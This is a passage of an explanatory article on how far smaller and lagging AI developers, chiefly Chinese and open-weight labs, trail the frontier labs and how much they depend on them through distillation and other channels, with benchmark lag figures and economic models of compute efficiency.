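# How Much Smaller and Lagging AI Developers Depend on the Frontier Labs

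## What it means for one AI developer to depend on another

General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, need so much computing power ("compute") that only a few companies can build the most capable ones. These frontier labs, developers whose best model is at or near the highest capability yet reached, are chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as of late 2026. A much larger group of followers has far less compute but stays close behind. The clearest case is China, whose best models trail the best American ones by about six months even though the United States has roughly sixteen times as much AI compute, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

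*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers three ways a lab short of compute might keep up with richer rivals: inventing better methods, replicating the rivals' methods, and training on the outputs of the rivals' models. Epoch AI doubts that poorer labs invent better methods than richer ones, which can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. The other two routes require a more advanced lab to learn from. If they matter as much as Epoch AI suspects, part of the followers' speed depends on the leaders' work.

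The best-known followers are Chinese start-ups, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Zhipu AI and MiniMax, and large Chinese technology companies, such as Alibaba and ByteDance. But a follower can be of any size or nationality. Amazon released a model called Ergo in December 2026, and Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that it scored below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on Amazon's own software engineering test. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes models that the chipmaker Nvidia and the company Reflection have released for business use. Some followers are not businesses. A Swiss public consortium, for example, trained a national model on public supercomputers. The boundary between followers and the frontier is also slightly unclear. Tom's Hardware's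 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on one popular index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between.

Many followers publish open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers set during training, and use them to run the model and usually to modify it. The standard definition of open source also requires the data recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included it.

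### Lag, catch-up time and dependence

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "six months behind." The observed lag is how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current capability. The catch-up time is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier.

The observed lag is a matter of record, at least once a benchmark is chosen. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first matched an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release in early November. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model coming out. (Ergo was 177 days behind.) The observed lag therefore grows daily until a follower releases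 something better, which is one reason to prefer averages. Epoch AI's averages are seven months for Chinese models since 2023 and four months for open-weight models since January 2026.

Catch-up time is a forecast and can be much longer than the observed lag. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, scaling01 put its observed lag at about five months. In the same analysis, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model from April, about eleven months after its launch.

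We can't tell from either number how the follower got where it is. For that we need a third quantity, the lag without the leaders, which is how far behind the follower would be if it could draw nothing from frontier labs. We can only estimate this lag, not observe it. Dependence is the lag without the leaders minus the observed lag, in months. An analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk expresses the same idea as "seven months plus X", where X is what Chinese labs gain from American advances.

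For example, suppose frontier capability has risen by 2 points a month on some scale and now stands at 160, while a follower's best model scores 148.

- The frontier passed 148 six months ago, so the observed lag is 6 months.
- If the follower also gains 2 points a month, its catch-up time is 6 months. If it gains only 1.5, the remaining 12 points take 8 months.
- Suppose that with no help from frontier labs the follower would have reached only 136, which the frontier passed a year ago. Then the lag without the leaders is 12 months, and the dependence is 12 − 6 = 6 months.

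These are close to ChinaTalk's figures for China (six to seven months observed, thirteen to fourteen without fast-following), but under this definition two followers that are both six months behind can depend on the leaders to very different degrees. Without fast-following, one might be a month further behind and the other a year. Speaking of a whole country's dependence is also risky. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* complains that after Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of training on its models' outputs in a February 2026 report, many people talked as if all of China did so.

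### What distillation copies

The most discussed form of help is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Knowing how developers build a model helps explain why distillation is so useful.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes two techniques that developers apply afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates high-quality solutions to problems. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts difficult problems and receives a reward when it solves them, which makes successful strategies more likely. RL takes a lot of compute because the model has to make many attempts to find a few good ones. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that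 American firms now spend more than half of their compute on RL-related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

A frontier lab has no stronger model to imitate, so it must do this search itself. A follower can instead collect the solutions that the leader's model writes out and train on those.

The word "distillation" originally meant something narrower. Google researchers introduced it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), at a time when the models in question recognized images and speech. Such a model gives each possible answer $i$ a raw score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

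$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The "temperature" $T$ is normally 1, and raising it flattens the probabilities. Suppose a large "teacher" model assigns a photograph probabilities of 90% for dog, 9% for wolf and 1% for cat. At $T = 2$ these become about 70%, 22% and 7%. The small "student" model learns to reproduce these softened probabilities $p_i$ by minimizing the cross-entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, where $q_i$ are its own probabilities at the same temperature. The researchers found that adding a small term that rewards the correct answer also helped. The softened probabilities teach the student that the photograph shows a dog, and also that this dog looks rather like a wolf and not much like a cat.

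An outsider who buys access to a commercial language model usually gets its text but not the full set of probabilities behind it. Most people now use "distillation" to mean a simpler method that needs only the text. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, the developer collects a stronger model's answers, usually through its paid programming interface (API), and trains its own model to predict them; "synthetic data" would be a better name. Each answer is only one draw from the stronger model's probabilities, so it carries less information than they would, but the method doesn't require access to that model's weights.

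According to CNAS, the follower can also use the stronger model to filter errors out of training data and to grade its own model's attempts during RL. Grading matters because it brings the leader's model into the part of training that imitation alone does not cover.

Distillation is common. Google makes its small Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*), and Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls the technique an industry standard among smaller developers. The dispute is over using it to build a competing product, which the leading American companies' terms of service forbid. Distillation does not copy a whole model. Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a Georgetown University research center, told the senators that it lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of training,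 and that it is unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese labs keep up. Epoch AI likewise expects that followers still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning of their own.

### The other channels, in both directions

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" for the whole set of advantages that come from following close behind, after the cyclist who rides in another's slipstream and spends less energy at the same speed. Besides outputs, the main channels are these:

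- **Ideas.** Knowing that something works saves a follower from exploring what doesn't: after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months, according to Epoch AI.
- **Staff.** Toner notes that a valuable training secret may be only a few sentences long, and that researchers often carry such secrets in their heads from one employer to the next.
- **Purchased data.** People in the Chinese industry told AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* that a frontier lab might pay about $10 million for a dataset with a month or two of exclusivity, after which followers buy part of it for $1–2 million. This is off-the-record anecdote.
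- **Research tools.** A follower's engineers can use a leader's model to write code, including the low-level chip code that makes experiments cheaper to run.

There is also outright theft, of secrets or of weights.

A follower can also get help indirectly. CNAS argues that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's capabilities, others can freely distill from that developer's model. Western developers may even benefit in turn. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's account, describes how the makers of Inkling, a Western model, could legally learn from Kimi when the terms for GPT and Claude prohibited doing the same with those models. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, observes that open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, which makes it unclear whom a follower has learned from.

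Some of these channels help the leaders too. Frontier labs read followers' papers and can hire their researchers. Help shortens a follower's lag only if it benefits the follower more than the leaders. Epoch AI points out that a shared technique doesn't close a gap, because if both sides become twice as efficient, a tenfold difference in compute is still tenfold.

And a dominant lab can hold followers back.

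- **Competition for chips.** The supply is short enough that, as 80,000 Hours notes, Amazon expects to be unable to meet its cloud customers' demand this year or next, so compute that one developer secures is compute another goes without.
- **Competition for staff.** By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power.
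- **Secrecy.** Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, which removes some of the most useful text to train on.
- **Withheld models.** Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its launch, and followers cannot distill a model that they cannot query.

Secrecy and withheld models mostly reduce the help followers get, so the observed lag already reflects them. Competition for chips and staff, however, would slow a follower even if it learned nothing from anybody. Suppose that in the example above, this competition sets the follower back two months. Its dependence is still six months, but its net benefit from the dominant labs is only four. If the dependence were small enough and the chip shortage severe enough, the net effect would be negative.

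### Three counterfactuals

Arguments about dependence often go wrong because people have different "what ifs" in mind. The same follower gives a different number for each.

**Followers lose access to frontier outputs.** They still have every other channel, including published ideas, job changes and resold data. If outputs account for four of the six months of dependence in the example, the lag gradually grows from six months to ten, because existing models keep what they have learned. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, estimates in the Hindustan Times article that a Chinese lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues, by contrast, that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress and that a cut-off would not stop or substantially slow it. That could be true even if overall dependence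 is large, provided most of it runs through other channels.

**Followers lose every benefit of following.** The lag is then what it would be if the leaders didn't exist, which is twelve months in the example. No policy could cause this, because nobody can make a follower forget that reasoning models are possible. For this reason, ChinaTalk suspects that the number for China is somewhat larger than estimates based on distillation alone imply.

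If the frontier itself slows, whether the leaders keep their lead depends on whether followers can keep up their speed with less to follow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for deliberately slowing frontier development, but he has also warned, in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that if American companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that do not slow "will pull ahead". That warning treats the followers' speed as independent of the leaders'. The Hindustan Times article instead compares the follower to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

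The example shows how much hangs on this. Let the frontier, at 160, slow from 2 points a month to 1.

- If the follower keeps gaining 2 points a month from its present 148, it draws level after 12 months. By then the slowdown has cost the leaders six months of progress, exactly the observed lag, as Amodei's warning implies.
- If the follower can only repeat what the frontier did six months earlier, it gains 2 points a month for another six months, while it works through progress the leaders have already made. Then it slows to 1 point a month as well and stays six months behind indefinitely.
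- If it has the leaders' help but could also advance by 2 points a month without it, starting from the 136 it would have reached alone, its independent work draws level after 24 months. The slowdown has then cost the leaders twelve months, which is the lag without the leaders.

This is a toy model, and the main uncertainty is whether a follower that reached 148 by borrowing from the leaders could keep advancing on its own. But the model does show that the observed lag may be the wrong measure of how long the leaders can delay without losing their lead.

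Delaying releases has a different effect, because the leaders keep improving in private. If they publish each model three months later than they otherwise would, a follower that advances only when the leaders publish will still look six months behind, but it will be nine months behind the models inside the labs. A follower that doesn't need the published models will seem to have cut the gap from six months to three without speeding up. ChinaTalk expects Chinese labs to behave more like the first kind, so release delays would probably preserve the true American lead and might widen it.

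## How far behind followers are on benchmarks

Only the observed lag can be measured directly, and almost every published figure for it comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks given to many models. The figures for 2026 range from about six weeks to ten months, and analysts can differ by half a year about the same model. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks and how analysts convert scores into months.

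### From test scores to one scale

A benchmark can distinguish between models only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for them. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and benchmarks on a single scale so that models released years apart can be compared. Epoch AI keeps that scale up to date as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

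The method resembles item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A student's chance of answering a question depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the models are the students, and the predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise as capability grows. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

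On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 150 scores 50% and a model at 158 scores 69%. If the difficulty were 110, the same models would score 98% and 99%, and the benchmark would be almost useless for telling which is better.

Ho and colleagues used a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, because overlapping results put all the models on one scale, but Epoch AI requires scores on at least four. The data determine only differences, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On this scale, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared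 with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that rating each model with a single number is a simplification. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their fit explains about four-fifths of the variation on average, and some of its errors are systematic. Claude models do better than predicted on a software engineering benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models do the reverse.

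The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular alternative, is a weighted average, and the company that runs it chooses the weights. In the version in use when Kimi K3 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 58% of the weight to four tests of coding and agentic work (multi-step tasks done with tools). The newer version in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a quarter each to knowledge work, coding, science and general tests. scaling01 considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor guide to general capability because the weights ignore how difficult and informative each benchmark is.

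A new version of an index can also leave older models without comparable scores. Globaia, which charts AI progress, switched to ECI in November 2026 because Artificial Analysis had re-scored only the newest models for version 5 of its index. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index that uses item response theory to compare models released years apart.

### The published figures

Epoch AI measures the lag of open-weight models by taking the best one available each day, finding the last date on which the frontier was no better, and counting the time since. Between January 1 and May 28, 2026, the lag averaged four months and the capability gap averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

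The four-month figure depends on a generous rule for ties. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recomputes the index many times on random resamples of the data. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older frontier model if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. If the open-weight model's best-estimate score had to be higher, the lag would be six months.

Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, illustrates the effect. Its ECI was 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159. The frontier had passed 151.6 on November 18, 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), so on the best estimates K2.6 was five months behind. If we treat any difference of less than three points as a tie, the frontier moved ahead only on February 5, 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and the lag falls to two and a half months. The five-month estimate is probably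 closer to the truth, because K2.6 was 8 points behind, and a frontier that gains 14 points a year needs about seven months to gain that many.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, treating scores within one point as equal. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which had come out fourteen months earlier. The lag for all open-weight models is shorter than the Chinese lag, partly because the best open-weight models before mid-2024 often came from Meta. Since then, the best Chinese open-weight models have been about as good as any other open-weight models.

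The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is one of two government bodies that run their own tests. Its scoring method is related to ECI but simpler, giving each question a difficulty but no slope. CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, the June flagship of Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), was similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. The assessment gives no lag in months, but going by release dates, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cybersecurity.

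*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the lag in cybersecurity alone. GLM-5.2 matched four-month-old closed models on 70 short tasks. On "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a closed model that was almost seven months old. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also cautions that the narrower gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

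Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its own figure for the cyber lag, from October 2026, based on a version of ECI that Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks. Most of these test whether a model can write exploits, code that takes advantage of a security flaw. The same list includes a result for reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Mozilla's report on open source AI bases its figure on work by METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, in human working time.

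| Measured by | What they compared | Models or period | Observed lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, ECI | since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, METR task lengths | 2026 | 4.4 months |
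| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | June 2026 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | June 2026 | about 4 months |
| AISI | Open-weight models, cybersecurity | January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Open-weight models, cybersecurity | April to June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
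| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

### Kimi K3 on two indexes

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding, at a time when American policymakers were relying on estimates of a six- to twelve-month lead. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results of its own, in which K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cybersecurity, long documents or advanced mathematics.

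Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model a score of 57 on its index, comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Using the dates of the American models just below and above K3 on that index, scaling01 estimates an observed lag of about 1.5 months, with a range of 1.2 to 1.6.

scaling01 had to calculate a preliminary ECI score for K3 from the few results then available, and got 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. That score puts K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex (February 5) and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 5), a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Mathematics partly explains the difference. On FrontierMath, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

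Fitting a trend line through each country's best models, instead of comparing K3 with its nearest neighbors, puts Chinese models 2.9 months behind American ones on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months behind on ECI. If these trends continue, Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on ECI. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi argues that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practice, and notes that its preliminary ECI score falls exactly on the existing Chinese trend. On that reading, K3 was an ordinary step forward that happened to suit the benchmarks people were watching.

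The projected catch-up time is longer. Mythos Preview had no official ECI, so scaling01 converted Anthropic's own version of the score and got 161. Moonshot's models have been gaining 13.8 points a year, which would bring them to 161 around December 23, 2026, or 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's launch (90% interval 7.1 to 10.6). Zhipu's trend gives 8.8 months, and the slower trend for China as a whole gives the eleven months mentioned earlier. Counted from K3's announcement instead of the April launch, the wait would be about five to eight months.

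K3 also fell well short of the frontier in cybersecurity tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. On 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of exploit, while the best models did so on 20.

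### Why the figures differ

The measured lag depends most on the mix of skills tested. CAISI (2025) found that Kimi K2 Thinking scored within a point of GPT-5 on a broad test of knowledge and slightly higher on a mathematics contest, but solved only 40% of one set of hacking challenges, against 73.5% for GPT-5. Such a model would show almost no lag on an index weighted towards knowledge and contest mathematics, but a large lag on one weighted towards long agentic tasks.

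The measured lag also depends on which days analysts count. AISI and CAISI compare release dates, so they measure a follower's lag on the day its new model appears, when the lag is shortest. Epoch AI averages over every day, including the wait for the next release. Suppose a follower releases a model every three months and is four months behind at each release. Its lag grows from four months to seven between releases, and averages five and a half. A follower with an average lag of four months is therefore closer to the frontier than one that is four months behind on release day.

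Finally, a follower's lag in months and its gap in points can move in opposite directions. Fable 5 scored 160 in June 2026 and, according to Globaia, Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. (Epoch AI refits the index as data arrive, so earlier scores may shift by a few points.) That 14-point gain took five months, while a gain of that size used to take a year. An 8-point gap is therefore equivalent to less than three months at the new pace, compared with about seven at the old one. A follower could thus cut its lag in months by more than half without narrowing the gap in capability.

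### Public tests and private tests

Anyone can download a public benchmark, so its questions can end up in training data. Even if they don't, a developer can train a model on similar tasks. The owners of private benchmarks keep the questions secret, and followers lag further behind the frontier labs on those.

In spring 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly 4–6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8–10 months on eight private ones, all of which have good records for both kinds of model. The lag is the number of months between the first closed model to reach a given score and the first open-weight model to reach it, measured at steps of five percentage points for most benchmarks. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several of these steps in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached them 4.3 months later.

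CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows a similar contrast. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On the suite CAISI had fixed in advance, V4 Pro was eight months behind. It scored 90% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 91% for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs between programming languages, it scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

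Secrecy can't explain all of this, though. Some of the apparent effect of private questions is probably due to their being harder. Nearly every model scored above 90% on the public mathematics contests in CAISI's suite, and the ECI equation implies that tests this easy can't reveal much of a gap. V4 Pro also did badly on a public set of hacking challenges, scoring 32% against 46% for Opus 4.6.

Other errors make followers look worse than they are. Many owners of private tests run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the developer, and a faulty installation lowers the score. Frontier labs have also had access to some "private" benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, had access to part of FrontierMath, which could have raised the scores of closed models. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models it tested, because it made no special effort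 to get their best performance.

There is at least one clear counterexample. On Artificial Analysis's entirely private benchmark of office work, which has thousands of input files, K3 scored 1543, behind only Fable 5 at 1574. K3 could not have memorized the answers, though its developer could have trained it for that general kind of work.

Epoch AI warns that its own estimate of the lag may be too short, because developers of open-weight models seem to tune more aggressively to public benchmarks. That seems right, but so many errors work in the opposite direction that the correction is probably smaller than the four-month difference between the public and private results.

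### Models the public has not seen

Most published estimates measure lag from the date a frontier lab releases a model, but the lab has had the model for longer. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024 and opened access to it on April 16, 2025. For any follower that matched o3, the lag is almost four months longer if measured from the announcement (though the model OpenAI released may have differed from the one it announced). Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview three and a half months before the public got Fable 5, the first generally available model of that class, on June 9.

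Hidden models don't always affect the observed lag, which depends on when the frontier passed the follower's level. K3 was so far below Mythos Preview that changing Mythos Preview's date would leave K3's lag the same. Followers also have their models before they release them, and Moonshot was presumably testing K3 for some time before July 16. Only the difference between the frontier lab's release delay and the follower's biases the lag. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing in American labs could add about a month to the true gap, and suspects that part of K3's apparent catch-up came from American labs holding back stronger models.

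### A steady lag fits any amount of dependence

Suppose the frontier's capability rises in a straight line, $L(t)=L_0+gt$, where $t$ is in months and $g$ is the monthly gain. Consider two followers.

- A towed follower can only reproduce what the frontier did six months earlier, so its capability is $F(t)=L(t-6)=L_0+g(t-6)$.
- An independent follower learns nothing from the frontier. It started six months' worth of progress behind and gains the same $g$ a month by its own efforts, so its capability is $F(t)=(L_0-6g)+gt$.

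The two formulas are the same, so both followers would appear in Epoch AI's data with a six-month lag on every date. But the independent follower has a dependence of zero, while the towed one might have fallen years behind without the leaders. The independent follower is a plausible case because growing supplies of chips and openly published research help every developer improve. We might therefore expect similar rates of progress even if nobody copied anybody.

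If the frontier changed speed, the two followers would diverge, but only after a delay, as in the earlier example of a slowdown. If the frontier's pace doubled, they would stay level with each other for six months. After a year, the towed follower would still be six months behind the frontier, while the independent one would be nine months behind.

Something like this happened in late 2024, when reasoning models more than doubled the frontier's pace and R1 followed o1-preview within months. A follower pulled along by the frontier would have behaved this way, but so would an independent lab that was already working on the same idea. We can't tell which it was from one episode.

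A shrinking lag is also hard to interpret. Since about autumn 2025, Chinese models have gained faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 offers several possible reasons, including distillation, tuning to well-known tests, the luck of having picked the two fastest Chinese labs to compare, and being able to see from the frontier labs' work which direction to take. Of these, only distillation and following the frontier labs' direction are forms of dependence, but the index would rise in the same way in every case.

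Comparing a follower's lag across skills gives only weak evidence of how much it relied on distillation. Frontier labs block many requests about hacking, so their models' outputs are harder to collect in that field. scaling01 reasons that a follower that relied heavily on distillation should therefore be weaker in cybersecurity than elsewhere, and cites GLM-5.2 as an example. That model was close to Opus 4.8 on Zhipu's own coding results but only level with the much older Opus 4.5 on AISI's cyber ranges. But CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 found a shorter lag in cybersecurity (about four months) than overall (about six). The comparison with Opus 4.8 also uses scores that Zhipu chose to publish, so tuning to public tests could produce the same pattern without any distillation.

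## Statistical studies of shared and private technical progress

Benchmark gaps alone can't explain how a follower keeps pace, so some researchers have also looked at how much compute goes into each model. They are trying to work out how much progress comes from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Methods matter more for the question of dependence, because a follower can copy them from others but has to pay for its own compute.

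### Falling training costs

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year because chips improve and developers find better methods. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses this trend to explain how capabilities spread.

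In their model, $i$ dollars buy $b=f_h(i)$ computing operations, and those operations yield performance $p=f_a(b)$. The function $f_h$ reflects hardware prices and $f_a$ reflects the quality of the methods. Combining them gives

$$p=f_c(i)=f_a\big(f_h(i)\big),\qquad f_c^{\,t+1}(i)>f_c^{\,t}(i)$$

so the same investment buys more performance each year. The access effect is that more developers can afford any given capability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, can do more with its existing budget. Suppose costs fall tenfold a year. A developer with $100 million will be able to reach today's $1 billion capability in a year's time, but by then $1 billion will buy what would cost $10 billion today. Capabilities spread, and the largest spenders still reach new ones first.

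The model's main weakness for judging dependence is that every developer has the same $f_c$. A small developer receives each improvement as soon as it exists, so the access effect is the same whether the frontier labs invented all the new methods or none of them. Pilz and colleagues write that the gap widens when large investors keep advances private and narrows when those investors release their models' weights, but they don't estimate the size of either effect.

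Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, put numbers on a similar model. They compare a "meek" developer, which always spends $1,000 on training, with a leader that starts at the same level and multiplies its spending by $g_i=3.57$ every year. Both benefit equally from better hardware ($g_h=1.4$ a year) and better methods ($g_a=2.8$). The measure of performance is loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. It falls with effective compute $C$, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, according to a published scaling law:

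$$L(C)=A\,C^{-\alpha}+L_0,\qquad A=1070,\ \alpha=0.155,\ L_0=1.7$$

$L_0$ is the unpredictability that no model can remove. After $t$ years the meek developer's loss exceeds the leader's by

$$\Delta L(t)=A\big[(g_ag_h)^tC_0\big]^{-\alpha}-A\big[(g_ag_hg_i)^tC_0\big]^{-\alpha}$$

where $C_0$ is about $10^{20}$ operations. With these values the gap grows for 3.3 years, to 0.20, by which time the leader is using 70 times as much compute. Then it shrinks. After ten years the leader has more than 300,000 times as much compute but the gap is only 0.09, because both losses are approaching the same floor.

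The result again assumes equal access to better methods, and it depends heavily on that assumption. If the meek developer got cheaper hardware but none of the better methods, the gap after ten years would be 0.49, more than five times as large. In a follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that companies may keep improvements secret. They add that the gap in loss would still close eventually as long as some progress is shared, but it could take much longer.

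The choice of scale matters just as much. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the two developers' scores always converge on a scale with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers. On a scale without one, they converge only if scores grow more slowly than $\log\log C$ (under a mild condition). Scores on scales like ECI grow much faster, roughly in line with $\log C$, so the meek developer would fall further behind on ECI every year. Both results can be true of the same two models. If the leader gets 99% of questions right and the follower 98%, they are only a point apart, but the follower makes twice as many errors and, by the scaling law, would need about 90 times as much compute to halve them.

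Real data are inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gap between the best models overall and the best in a fixed price range narrowed over time, while the gap between the best models overall and models of a fixed size stayed constant or widened.

Real followers also have growing budgets. On a scale that grows with the log of effective compute, $\log C$, a follower stays the same number of points behind if its effective compute grows as fast as the leader's. The fairly steady ECI gap of 7 to 8 points between open-weight and closed models therefore suggests that followers' effective compute has grown about as fast as the leaders', through their own spending, methods learned from the leaders, or both.

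### Separating shared methods from private ones

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much methods differ between companies. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models. They measured each model's performance by its score, corrected for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They calculated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model reads). Most of the models come from a public leaderboard of open-weight models. For large proprietary models, whose developers rarely disclose parameter and token counts, they relied on outside estimates.

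Their regression is

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i}=\beta_0+\beta_c\log_{10}c_i+\delta_t+\nu_j+\varepsilon_i$$

where $y_i$ is the score of model $i$ and $c_i$ is its training compute. The left-hand side, the log-odds of the score, stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where each point is harder to gain. The remaining terms divide up whatever compute doesn't explain:

- $\delta_t$ is shared progress, the average improvement among all models released in the same period. There are three periods of nine months to a year.
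- $\nu_j$ is the company effect, which is how much better developer $j$'s models score than those of small developers with the same compute and release period.
- $\varepsilon_i$ is everything peculiar to one model.

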